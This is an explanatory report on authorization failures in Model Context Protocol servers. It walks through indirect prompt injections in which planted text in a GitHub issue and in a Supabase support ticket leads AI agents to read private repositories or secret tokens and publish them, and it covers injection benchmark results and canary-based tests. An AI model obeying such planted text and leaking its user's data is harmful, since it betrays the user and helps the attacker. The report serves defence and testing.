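# Authorization failures disclosed in Model Context Protocol servers and agent integrations

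## How an agent's tool call is authorized, and the ways permission can fail

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside software and data. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. It has become the usual way to connect AI agents to services such as GitHub, for hosting code, and Asana, for tracking work. An agent is a language model that acts through software as well as writing text. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits, a fourfold rise within the year.

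An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent and runs them when called, usually with a credential that it holds or receives. An MCP client is the part of an AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, that connects to a server and passes on the model's requests. Each request is a tool call, which consists of an operation's name and its arguments.

Authorization is the decision whether to carry out a call for a given principal, meaning the person, organization or program on whose authority the request is made. When a developer's assistant opens a file on GitHub, the developer is the principal, even though software sent the request. The authorization boundary separates what a principal may read or change from what it may not. For example, the developer may read an employer's private repositories, which store the code and history of projects, but not a stranger's.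 On a service that many organizations share, each customer organization is a tenant. Two companies that keep task lists on Asana are separate tenants, and neither should receive the other's lists.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers and vendors disclosed cases in which MCP servers and similar agent integrations let data cross authorization boundaries. To distinguish these cases, readers need to know what each program checks between a user's request and a database row.

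### From the user's sentence to the service

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to look at the open issues (bug reports and requests, which anyone can file) on one of their public repositories. The assistant's vendor checks the developer's sign-in but doesn't pass it on to any later component. The application, which the protocol's documents call the host, sends the model the developer's request along with descriptions of the available tools.

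A model requests a tool call by returning text that names the tool and fills in its arguments. The text carries no credential and doesn't record who wanted the call made, so the host is the first place the call can be stopped. A draft architecture page from the Model Context Protocol limits each client to one server and makes the host responsible for enforcing consent and handling the user's authorization decisions. Many applications do this with just a dialog box and an "approve" button. *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), describes human approval as the main defence against agents' mistakes and often the only one. This defence is weak because the person approves calls one at a time and may see nothing odd in any of them.

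The credentials a client presents depend on where the server runs. A local server runs on the user's own machine and exchanges messages with the client over standard input and output (stdio). Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the current text of the rules, tells such servers to take their credentials from the environment, the settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. GitHub's instructions for its local server follow this pattern. The user creates a personal access token, a secret string that gives access to the account within chosen permissions (scopes), and stores it in an environment variable. The server attaches the token to its requests, and GitHub's programming interface (API) checks whether the token is valid and covers the repository. The local server has no separate way to identify the person behind a call, so anyone who can steer the agent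 acts with the user's token.

A remote server listens on the web, and for it the rules prescribe OAuth, the standard that lets a person grant one program limited access to an account held elsewhere. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it with the status code 401 and points to a document that names its authorization server, the service that signs users in and issues tokens.
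2. The client opens a browser window at the authorization server, stating the MCP server for which it wants a token. The user signs in and approves.
3. The client receives a short-lived code and exchanges it for an access token, again naming the intended MCP server.
4. The client attaches the token to every request from then on. The MCP server must check that the token is valid and that it names this server as its intended recipient, or audience. A valid token with too few scopes should draw a different refusal, 403, with a list of what is missing.

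GitHub added this kind of sign-in to its remote server in September 2025 and described it as safer than personal access tokens because the credentials are short-lived and renew automatically (GitHub, 2025).

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so a server with no check at all still conforms. An MCP guide strongly recommends authorization wherever a server handles user-specific data such as emails or documents. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, cites a scan by the security company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services reachable on the public internet in late April 2026. That figure does not measure how many would carry out a stranger's tool call.

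To carry out the tool call, the MCP server must call the service behind it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server to pass along the token it received from the client. The server must use a separate token, issued by the service's own authorization server, which the service then checks. If the data is in a database, the database makes the last check, based on the database role that opened the connection. Supabase, a company that hosts databases built on the open-source system PostgreSQL (Postgres), offers a read-only mode for its MCP server. According to Archestra's *Connect Supabase to your AI assistants*, which reproduces Supabase's instructions, the server in this mode runs queries as a Postgres user that cannot write. The database therefore rejects any change the model requests.

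Every check on this path tests whether a credential grants access to a resource. GitHub can verify that a token covers a private repository, but it cannot determine whether the developer wanted that repository opened or whether a stranger's bug report prompted the model to open it.

### How an outsider borrows a user's permissions

A stranger's text can have that effect because a language model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the content that tools return as one sequence. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) argues that models cannot reliably weigh instructions by where they came from. He coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this weakness, after SQL injection, in which a program treats a user's input as a database command.

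In indirect prompt injection, the form that matters for tool calls, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. For example, if an assistant has access to a mailbox, anyone can give it text to read by sending an email. An attacker could send one instructing it to forward the owner's password-reset emails to a stranger.

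An agent that obeys an outsider's instructions has become a confused deputy, the security term for a program that is tricked into using its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them. For example, an outsider who cannot open a developer's private repository can file an issue containing instructions for the developer's assistant, which will read the issue and has access to the repository.

The protocol's documents use the phrase more narrowly, for MCP servers that act as proxies to another company's service and identify themselves there with one fixed client ID. An attacker with a stolen authorization code can obtain a token through such a proxy without the user's consent, so the protocol requires the proxy to ask the user about each newly registered client. This requirement doesn't help with the planted issue, because the developer has already approved the assistant that misbehaves.

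### Flow failures and enforcement failures

The cases fall into two groups, depending on whether any program failed to apply a limit. In a flow failure, the principal was entitled to make every call, but the sequence of calls carries data across a boundary the user meant to keep. In an enforcement failure, the server's code gives a caller something it was never permitted to have.

The GitHub case is a flow failure. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes how researchers Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner planted an issue in a public repository and had an agent read it. The agent then gathered information about the user's private repositories and published it in a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone could view. The user's token allowed the agent to read the issue, read the private repositories and open the pull request. GitHub's privacy setting controls who may read a repository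 but not where an authorized reader may copy its contents, and the user had no other setting to restrict that.

Datadog Security Labs examined an enforcement failure in an MCP server for Postgres databases that was advertised as read-only. The server ran each query in a read-only transaction, in which Postgres rejects every change, and then rolled the transaction back. But the underlying software library accepted several statements in one string, which let a caller escape the transaction and write to the database. This did not require deceiving a model, because a person could make the same tool call by hand.

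The Postgres example also shows that the credential alone does not determine what a caller may do. The database account behind that server may well have had write permission; the limit was in the server's code. A workable test is to check whether a correctly working server should have carried out each recorded call for this principal, given the credential and every restriction the server undertook to impose. The failure is in the flow if every call passes this test, and in enforcement if any call does not.

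Some cases are harder to classify. A user may grant far more access than the task needs by accepting the default settings. Supabase, for example, warns that its server can reach every project in the account unless the user names one. If an agent then leaks data from another project, this is a flow failure because the server enforced the permissions the user granted, though the overly broad default contributed. Both kinds of failure can also occur in one attack, as when planted text might lead an agent to send a call that breaks a server's read-only limit. Fixing the server would stop that attack, but the agent would remain just as vulnerable to other planted text.

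Published taxonomies group these failures differently. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) sorts 38 threats into five categories, each meant to group threats that need the same class of countermeasure. It puts confused deputies, excessive permissions and failures to isolate tenants in one category, "Access Control & Logic Drift". That grouping is too coarse for a tester, because these failures need different tests and fixes. A tester can expose a mix-up between tenants with two test accounts and no model, and the fix is in the server code. Exposing an agent that misuses a valid token requires a test with planted content, and the fix is a narrower token or a different set of tools.

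### The lethal trifecta as a test

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick way to find where flow failures can occur. An agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. To apply the test, one lists every tool the agent can reach, marks which of the three each tool supplies, and checks whether the tools together supply all three, since one server may provide access to private data and another a way to send it out. Willison criticizes MCP for encouraging users to mix tools from different sources in this way.

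A single MCP server can combine the three conditions for data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. GitHub's server does this, and Willison (2025) observed in July that Supabase's does too. Supabase's read-only mode removes one way to send data out, because the agent can no longer pass data to the attacker by writing it into the database. Willison still considered the risk enormous. His earlier essay explains how easily other tools can provide another way out, since any tool that makes a web request, loads an image or shows a link for the user to click can send data to an attacker.

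The test shows what an agent could do, but not how likely an attack is to succeed. Models do not respond the same way every time, and vendors sell filters that they say catch, for example, 95% of attacks. Willison calls that a failing grade for security, where an attacker can keep rephrasing until something gets through. He notes that vendors have usually fixed such holes in their own products by blocking the agent's means of sending data out, and he advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid combining all three properties. The advice is sound but restrictive, since an assistant that reads mail and sends replies already has all three. The test also covers only data theft. An injected instruction to delete records needs only untrusted content and a tool that can write, so it can work even if the agent cannot send data out.

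The test misses enforcement failures for a different reason. When a server confuses two tenants, an honest user asks an ordinary question and receives another company's data in the answer. This can happen even if the agent has none of the untrusted content that the test looks for, and no one has to smuggle the data out, because the server itself delivers it to the wrong caller. The test also depends on declared limits being enforced. A reviewer who marks a server as read-only, and so rules out one way for data to leave, is relying on code like the Postgres server's.

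### What the protocol has required since 2024

The launch version of MCP, dated 5 November 2024, left authentication and authorization out of its core specification and let clients and servers agree on their own schemes (Model Context Protocol, *Overview*, 2024).

The 26 March 2025 revision added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1 and labels that let a server describe a tool as read-only or destructive, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025). These labels inform the client but do not block tool calls. The revision's authorization text (Model Context Protocol, 2025) also allowed an MCP server to issue tokens itself. Such a server could send the user to a third party to sign in, store the third party's token, and give the client a new token tied to the stored one. Every developer who chose this design had to write code that kept the two sets of tokens correctly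 matched.

The changelog for the protocol's 18 June 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) classes MCP servers as OAuth resource servers and requires clients to name the intended recipient when they request a token, so that a malicious server cannot obtain one that works elsewhere. Parecki (2025) wrote in a summary the same day that MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or handle sign-in. The change would not have stopped the GitHub attack demonstrated the month before, because that attack used a genuine token that never left the program meant to hold it.

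The 25 November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol lets a client ask the user for more scopes when an operation needs them (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2025). A client that does this can start with a narrow token, which reduces what a misled agent can reach.

The current revision of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, ties a client's credentials to the authorization server that issued them and adds a check against mix-up attacks, in which a hostile authorization server tries to get a code that an honest one issued (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Authorization servers "should" include the issuer's name in the response, and clients must compare it when it is present. If the name is missing, the client must reject the response only if the authorization server has advertised that it sends the name, and otherwise proceeds. This rule is looser than the summary in *MCP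 has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026), which describes the check as a duty on clients to validate the issuer's name in the response.

The same revision removed sessions, the server-side memory that linked one call to the next. A server that needs such memory now issues a handle, an identifier such as a basket number, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. The release-candidate notes from the Model Context Protocol (2026) describe this as an advantage because the model can see handles and carry them between tools. Kale objects that anyone who can read or insert text in the conversation can then use a handle as a credential, though this is true only if the server accepts the handle by itself. When a server uses the protocol's authorization, each request still carries an access token, and the server can prevent this misuse by checking on every call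 that the handle belongs to the token's owner. The protocol leaves that check to the server's developer, and omitting it is an enforcement failure.

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, judges that the July changes apply long-established OAuth practice and add no fundamentally new authorization concepts. The four revisions since the launch have added authorization rules on who may obtain a token, where it is valid and what it covers. None of these rules determines whether data from one permitted call may go into the next, and this gap matters more for the cases below than the lack of new concepts.

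### The main cases

Published accounts do not always separate demonstrations from attacks on real victims. Shen and colleagues list a theft of private GitHub data among real-world incidents and attribute it to attackers, but it appears to be the same case that Willison credits to Milanta and Beurer-Kellner. Gaire and colleagues likewise describe the Supabase case as a real-world incident. In the table, "demonstration" means researchers ran the attack in a setting they controlled, and "live fault" means a service had the flaw while customers were using it. The Slack entry predates MCP and comes from Willison's list of earlier attacks of the same type.

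| Case | Date | Boundary crossed | Kind of failure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack's AI assistant | August 2024 | Private messages to an attacker | Flow | Demonstration |
| GitHub MCP server | May 2025 | Private repositories to a public pull request | Flow | Demonstration |
| Asana MCP server | June 2025 | One tenant's data to another tenant | Enforcement | Live fault |
| Supabase MCP server | July 2025 | Protected database rows to the writer of a support ticket | Flow | Demonstration |
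| Postgres MCP server | 2025 | Read-only access to write access | Enforcement | Demonstration |

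## GitHub: private repository contents published through a public pull request

Invariant Labs, an AI security company in Zurich, published this attack on 26 May 2025. Research engineer Marco Milanta and chief technology officer Luca Beurer-Kellner carried it out through GitHub's official MCP server. They used demonstration repositories, so no customer lost data.

### The demonstration

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner describe this order of events:

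1. The owner of a GitHub account has a public repository with a simple Pacman game and several private repositories with personal projects. The owner connects Claude Desktop to the account through the MCP server, which gives the agent access to all of them.
2. An outsider files an issue on the Pacman repository.
3. The owner asks Claude 4 Opus, at the time a very recent Anthropic model, to look at the repository's open issues.
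4. The agent works through the list, reaches the planted issue and follows it, reading data from the private repositories.
5. The agent opens a pull request on the Pacman repository that contains what it found.

The planted text was in ordinary, readable English. According to heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, it praised the project and asked for more information about its author in the readme file, the page that introduces a project. It also said that the author didn't care about privacy and asked for a list of the author's other repositories.

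The pull request named a private project, Jupiter Star, and gave the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. As heise points out, the readme did not change. But the pull request was already public, so rejecting it would not have undone the leak.

The owner had a chance to stop the agent earlier, because Claude Desktop by default asks the user to confirm each tool call. One call would have named a private repository during a job that concerned only the public one, and the last would have shown the salary in the text of the pull request. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner observe that many users choose "Always Allow" instead of confirming each call, and stop watching what the agent does. They don't say which setting their own run used. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes the underlying problem as confirmation fatigue. Prompts protect only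 users who check the details, and a developer who uses an agent intensively gets so many that checking each one becomes a burden.

### Why Invariant did not blame the server's code

Invariant calls this pattern a toxic agent flow, in which indirect prompt injection sets off a harmful sequence of tool calls even though each tool is trustworthy and works as intended. The company had earlier described tool poisoning, in which the attacker controls a tool and hides instructions in it. Checking tools before installing them helps against tool poisoning but not against this attack, because the hostile text arrived as data from GitHub, through a server that GitHub wrote.

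The server carried out valid requests under a token that covered them, so Milanta and Beurer-Kellner wrote that its code had no flaw and that GitHub could not solve the problem alone by patching it. Their announcement contradicts this reasoning by also describing "a critical vulnerability" in the server. Invariant also had products to sell for this problem, a policy tool called Guardrails and a scanner called MCP-scan. DevClass notes that such tools are not a complete fix either.

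Some programmers thought that Invariant placed too little responsibility on GitHub. One commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, argued that the server holds the token and could at least ask the user before writing to a public repository. GitHub could reasonably add such a check, and it has since added several protections to the server. But the server receives only the calls made to it. Those calls don't show whether a sentence in a pull request came from the owner, from a private file or from the model's own summary of one, and they don't include anything the agent sends through another company's tool. GitHub can make the attack harder, but whoever assembles the agent has to deal with the remaining risk.

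### The objection that a narrower token would have prevented it

The most common reply on Hacker News was that Invariant had shown nothing new. GitHub lets users restrict fine-grained tokens to chosen repositories, so if the owner had given the agent a token for the Pacman repository only, GitHub would have refused every private read. One commenter compared the finding to a familiar kind of weak bug report, which shows at length that an attacker who takes over a program can do whatever the program is allowed to do.

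Beurer-Kellner agreed in the same discussion that overly broad tokens were part of the problem, but said that people want general agents that they don't have to unlock one repository at a time. Invariant's write-up adds that token permissions are often too rigid for the work. For example, a developer who changes a software library may want the agent to update the programs that use it, which may be in other repositories, both public and private. A token that covers both makes the attack possible again.

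Other commenters described why broad tokens are so common. One imagined a user who looks at 20 or 30 separate permissions, gives up and creates a token that never expires and grants access to everything. Another said they had done this because they could not find the right combination of permissions for the job. A third could not find a setting that gave access to their own repositories but not to those of the organizations they belonged to. These are anecdotes, but they come from the kind of people who would have to create narrower tokens.

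The objection is right about the mechanism, and a narrow token is still the best defence for a job that concerns one repository. But it doesn't show that the attack is trivial. The weak bug reports start with the attacker already in control of the program and omit how that happened, whereas in this demonstration the attacker took over the agent by filing an issue.

### What each defence would have stopped

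This kind of attack succeeds only if the agent reads the outsider's text, then reads private data, then publishes that data. Each defence acts on one or two of these steps.

| Defence | Active by default? | Step it acts on | Would it have stopped the demonstration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming each tool call | Yes, in Claude Desktop | Private read and publication | Only if the owner read the prompts |
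| Token for the public repository only | No | Private read | Yes |
| One repository per session | No | Private read | Yes, for the contents of private repositories |
| Secret scanning (August 2025) | Yes, on the remote server | Publication | No |
| Removal of hidden text (December 2025) | Yes | Reading the issue | No |
| Lockdown mode (December 2025) | No | Reading the issue | Yes, if it also covers lists of issues |
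| Read-only mode | No | Publication | Yes |

Limiting the token to the public repository would keep private contents out of the agent's reach, but the agent would be just as easy to mislead. It would still read the planted issue and might obey it, for instance by opening an absurd pull request.

Invariant proposed a rule limiting an agent to one repository per session, which a program between the agent and the server can enforce. If two tool calls in a session act on repositories with different names or owners, the rule blocks the later call. It checks owners as well as names because two people can each have a repository with the same name. In the demonstration, the agent first requested the issues of the Pacman repository. A later request for a file in a private repository would have had a different repository name, so the rule would have blocked it before the agent read any private data.

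The rule doesn't depend on recognizing hostile text, so an attacker can't get around it by rewording the issue. It also doesn't depend on knowing which repositories are private. The user doesn't have to choose a repository in advance, as with a token, because the first call determines it. Invariant's claim that the agent remains fully functional within its permitted bounds is overstated, because a developer can't have the agent work on two repositories at once. Beurer-Kellner's own argument against narrow tokens was that they create this same problem.

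The rule also depends on which tools it lists and which arguments it compares. A search across the whole account may not name a repository, so there may be nothing to compare. That gap matters because the leaked data included the name of a private project, which a listing of the owner's repositories would reveal. The rule, as published, also does not cover other ways of sending data out. An agent could read hostile text on a web page, open one private repository and email its contents without violating the rule, because it accessed only one repository.

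Commenters on Hacker News suggested a looser rule that would block every tool that can write to a public place once a session has read private data. The agent could still read as many repositories as the job required. This rule would have stopped the pull request, but it would also stop a legitimate one that drew on private code. Enforcing it requires a program to identify which destinations are public and to track whether the session has read private data through any connected server.

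**Secret scanning.** Since August 2025, GitHub's remote server has checked agents' tool calls to public repositories and blocked those that contain exposed secrets, such as tokens, keys and credentials. The user can override a block. If the private repositories had held a password for a cloud service, this check might have caught it in the text of the pull request. GitHub acknowledged in its announcement that the feature won't stop leaks of data that isn't secret in this sense. A salary or a plan to move abroad appears as ordinary text, and all three items that Invariant named in its account would have passed the check.

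In December 2025, GitHub began to clean the text of issues and pull requests before it reaches the model. The server removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML, and text in code blocks that GitHub's pages do not display. Without this step, an attacker could write an issue that looks harmless to a person but contains instructions for the model. It would not have changed Invariant's issue, which had no hidden text. But the model and the maintainer now see much the same text, so a maintainer who reads the issues first has a chance of spotting an attack.

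In the same month, GitHub introduced **lockdown mode**, which the user must switch on. It withholds content in public repositories unless the content's author has push access, meaning permission to change the repository's code. If the agent requests an issue filed by a stranger without that access, the server returns an error. The server also omits strangers' comments from the discussions it passes on. Private repositories are unaffected. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026), a hands-on check from August, describes the same rule about push access.

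Lockdown is the only one of these measures that keeps the stranger's visible words from the model, but that is a serious drawback when maintainers ask an agent to look at open issues, because they largely want to learn what strangers have reported. When a user proposed such a filter in 2025, DevClass called it interesting but crude, because it would hide many useful contributions. GitHub's documentation for automated workflows now says users may turn lockdown off for jobs such as sorting incoming issues and detecting spam, provided the workflow has other safety controls. The owner in the demonstration asked the agent to do much the same job.

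The mode's coverage also needs checking. GitHub's announcement names seven operations that lockdown affects, such as reading one issue or the comments on a pull request. It doesn't name the tool that lists a repository's issues, and the agent in the demonstration found the planted text through such a list. The later documentation describes the filter more broadly, as covering issues, pull requests, comments and discussions. Even a complete filter would select text by who posted it, so it would let through a customer's email that a trusted colleague pasted into an issue. Lockdown also had a flaw of the kind in which a server fails to keep track of who is calling.

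**Read-only mode and shorter tool lists.** GitHub's guide to the server describes a setting that lets the agent read issues, pull requests and code but not push changes. With it, the agent in the demonstration could have read the salary but not published it through GitHub. Since December 2025, users can also enable tools individually. GitHub presented this mainly as a way to save space in the model's input, but it can also improve security by, for example, withholding the tool that opens pull requests from an agent that only summarizes issues. With either setting, the agent may still be able to leak data through other connected servers.

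### How well current models resist injection

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner called the injections that worked on Claude 4 Opus "relatively simplistic". They concluded that a well-trained model would not be enough, because training cannot anticipate what each organization wants to keep separate. Models have since become much harder to mislead, which raises the question of whether a developer can now rely on the model without other defences.

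*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on the largest public test, a contest run by the security company Gray Swan in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts to attack AI agents. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and the attack also met a test for concealment. About 3% of attempts succeeded. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, and a model's family mattered more than its capability. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation, unlike a stranger filing an issue on GitHub.

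Gray Swan then turned attacks from its contests into a fixed test. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, gives results for 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. In the scenarios where the agent works through tools, as in the GitHub case, the success rate after 15 attempts was 0.0%. The most robust model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the test without the Claude models' special protections against injection.

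Some prompt-injection attacks also succeeded in OpenAI's own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for indirect attacks on the three GPT-5.6 models. Attacks that came directly from the user succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol only about 0.05% of the time. Cross's (2026) *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* implies that just under 3% of indirect attacks succeeded against the later GPT-6 Sol.

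Other test sets produce quite different numbers. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October that covers mostly older models, found that 19.6% of attacked runs ended in a compromise on average, as judged by another language model. Newer or more capable models did not always do better. GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of runs and the smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. The security company PromptArmor says its benchmark *FrontierBreach* is the only one known to have produced successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the result, but its statement also implies that the attacks in the other known tests failed against that model.

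Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains to find wording that works, to test how a model fares against someone who keeps adjusting the text. A fixed set of attacks can't show this. In 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, the older version of Shade succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts. A new version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model in the same scenarios.

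Fable 5.1 did better against the new version, with attacks succeeding in 56.87% of attempts, or 12.80% when a separate filter checked incoming text for injections. When a safety classifier flags a request as possible hacking, Anthropic's system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which happened to about 64% of the requests in this test. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A user who chose Fable 5.1 for its stronger resistance to attacks would not have had that protection when a request was passed to Opus 4.8.

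Anthropic regards this test as far more favorable to the attacker than real conditions, because Shade trained on the same 40 scenarios and had many attempts. It argues that real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking and risk discovery each time they try. That argument is weaker for GitHub than for most targets, because the server is open source and anyone can get the popular clients, so an attacker can build a close copy of a maintainer's setup and practice on it in private. An attacker can also file more than one issue. In Anthropic's July tests, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time.

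These figures will soon be out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. Anthropic also replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Gray Swan has kept rerunning its contest, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public contest, with large prizes, to attack agents as companies deploy them.

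Given these measurements, a single crude attempt like the issue that fooled Claude 4 Opus would probably fail against the strongest current models. But the measurements don't justify giving an agent a token for every repository, because an attacker who keeps trying still succeeds some of the time, and one success is enough to publish a private file. A narrow token prevents the agent from reading the private repository, regardless of how the issue is worded or which model the agent uses.

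Users also now have an option between confirming everything and choosing "Always Allow". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now starts by default in an "auto mode", in which one filter checks incoming text and another blocks tool calls that look dangerous. In Anthropic's tests of agents that use a web browser, this mode stopped every attack on Fable 5.1 across 110 scenarios. However, the attacks were originally written against an older model, and the test did not cover GitHub's tools.

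### Testing for the same failure

A tester can repeat the demonstration with two GitHub accounts. The owner's account has a public and a private repository, and the outsider's account has no push access to either. The tester puts a canary in the private repository, which is a harmless string that appears nowhere else, such as an invented project name. The canary shouldn't look like a password or key, because secret scanning might block it even if ordinary private data could still leak the same way. A second canary, an invented fact such as a salary, helps to catch an agent that paraphrases what it has read.

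The outsider then files a visible issue on the public repository that in effect asks for information from the owner's other repositories. The owner asks the agent to look at the open issues, using the same client, token, connected servers and approval settings as in daily work. The tester logs every tool call and notes which model answered, since a fallback can switch models partway through.

Afterwards the tester signs in as the outsider and searches for the canary in everything the agent made public, including each pull request's title, description and changed lines, commit messages, branch names, comments, new issues and gists (short standalone files that GitHub's server can create). The tester should also read this material, because an agent may reword or encode the canary. The log will record anything the agent sent out through another server.

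If the canary appears in any of these places, the test has failed. If the log shows that the agent read the private repository but published nothing, the agent followed the outsider's instructions up to the point of publishing. If the agent never opened the private repository, the tester still doesn't know whether a setting prevented it or the model declined.

To settle that question, the owner can directly tell the agent to copy the canary into a pull request on the public repository. A token limited to the public repository or a working session rule will stop the copy even if the model tries to comply. If the canary appears in the pull request, only the model's judgement protects the private repository from the next malicious issue.

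The tester should also run the original request with no planted issue, to see whether the agent opens private repositories unprompted. With lockdown mode on, the tester should separately request the list of issues and the planted issue by number, because the server may filter only one of them. A model that follows the planted instructions once in a hundred attempts will usually pass a single test, so the tester should vary the wording of the issue and repeat the test. The number of runs depends on how rare a failure they need to detect.

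## Supabase: a support ticket read with a database role that skips row-level rules

Database rules can limit which rows of a table each user can read. In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated that these rules do not protect data from an AI agent whose database role is exempt from them. The demonstration used Cursor, Supabase's MCP server and a support ticket from an attacker posing as a customer.

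### Who can read which rows

Postgres, the database system behind Supabase, makes two checks before it returns data. A grant determines whether a database role may perform an operation, such as reading or inserting, on a table. Row-level security then determines which rows the operation covers. Supabase's *Row Level Security* compares each rule, called a policy, to a condition that Postgres adds to every query. If a policy limits customers to their own tickets, a customer who requests all tickets gets only their own, and Postgres reports no error.

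Postgres does not apply row-level policies to roles that have the `bypassrls` attribute. On Supabase, these include the administrative role `service_role` and the default administrator role, `postgres`. They exist for jobs that need access to every row. Supabase warns developers never to put the secret key for `service_role` in a browser or give it to customers.

General Analysis's support system had one set of tables for tickets and their messages, and another table, `integration_tokens`, for the secret keys that connect the product to other services. Two companies have retold the setup in detail: Pomerium, which sells a gateway for controlling agents' access, in *When AI Has Root*, and Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers, in *Defending against MCP prompt injection attacks*. Access was as follows, with "support worker" meaning the human who answers tickets:

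| Who connects | Database role | Tickets | Integration tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Restricted customer role | Their own | None |
| Support worker | Limited support role | Those assigned to them or their team | None |
| Developer's AI agent | `service_role` | All | All |

### The demonstration as three database operations

Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes General Analysis's description of the attack. The attacker files a ticket with instructions addressed to the coding agent. Later a developer asks Cursor's agent to list the latest support tickets. Three database operations follow:

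1. The agent reads the ticket, and the attacker's text enters the model's input.
2. The agent reads the `integration_tokens` table, as the text requests.
3. The agent inserts what it found into the ticket as a new message.

The customer then reloads the ticket page and sees the tokens.

The developer asked only for the first operation. But all three are SQL statements, and Supabase's server has one general tool for running SQL, `execute_sql`. A control applied per tool therefore cannot distinguish between them.

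Gaire and colleagues observe that the support worker could not have opened the token table. Deceiving that person would have gained the attacker nothing, so the attack depended on a reader with broader access reading the same ticket. They also argue that the attack was detectable, because no normal support task reads `integration_tokens`. An alert on that table would be easy to add and useful, but the insert can follow the read within seconds, so the alert might come too late to prevent the leak and the company would have to replace its tokens.

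Weights & Biases also recreated the flaw for a tutorial, using a file of mock data instead of a Supabase database. The tutorial illustrates the pattern but does not independently confirm General Analysis's result.

### What each side's claims establish

General Analysis wrote that the agent's role "bypasses all row-level security (RLS) protections". Supabase responded in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* on 16 September 2025 that MCP does not bypass row-level security, which it said remains "fully enforced". It added that the server may run at a higher privilege, as it did in this case.

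The two companies describe the same events. Postgres skipped the policies for an exempt role, as designed, and kept applying them to customers and support workers, so this was a flow failure rather than a database defect. But "fully enforced" is misleading about the agent's own connection, where no policy limited what the agent read. Supabase's own documentation describes `service_role` as a way to bypass row-level security.

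Rewriting the policies would not have helped a developer, because even a policy that hid every token from everyone would have had no effect on this agent. The agent needed a role that the policies apply to. Supabase's reply did not name the role it used, but the result would have been the same with `postgres`.

Supabase also said that no customer had reportedly suffered a data leak through MCP. That supports treating the case as a demonstration, but it doesn't rule out a leak, because the harmful queries come from a legitimate account and a developer who doesn't log them may not notice one.

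A Supabase engineer who worked on the server said publicly that General Analysis had neither followed the company's disclosure process nor answered its messages. If so, users had less warning than they should have had, but this has no bearing on whether the attack worked. He also said that Supabase had added protections a few weeks earlier and that the published attack had stopped working after that, so the demonstration may describe an older version of the server. He called the protections mitigations and didn't claim that they had solved the problem.

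### Which controls stop which operation

| Control | Reading the ticket | Reading the tokens | Writing them into the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | Goes ahead | Depends on the read-only role | Blocked |
| Limit to one project | Goes ahead | Goes ahead if both tables are in that project | Goes ahead |
| Database and notebook tools off | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Warnings around query results | Goes ahead | Model may decline | Model may decline |
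| Manual approval | Developer approves | Blocked if the developer reads the query | Blocked if the developer reads the query |
| Confirmation of destructive SQL | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Probably goes ahead |
| Role limited to the ticket tables | Goes ahead | Blocked | No tokens to write |

In read-only mode, Postgres rejects the insert, which is the last step of the demonstration. By then the tokens may already be in the model's input, and another connected tool could still send them out. The mode also disables Supabase's other tools for making changes, such as the one that deploys code.

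The read-only role's attributes determine whether the agent can read the tokens in this mode. PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles* lists a built-in role that can read every table but is still subject to row-level security unless an administrator adds `bypassrls`.

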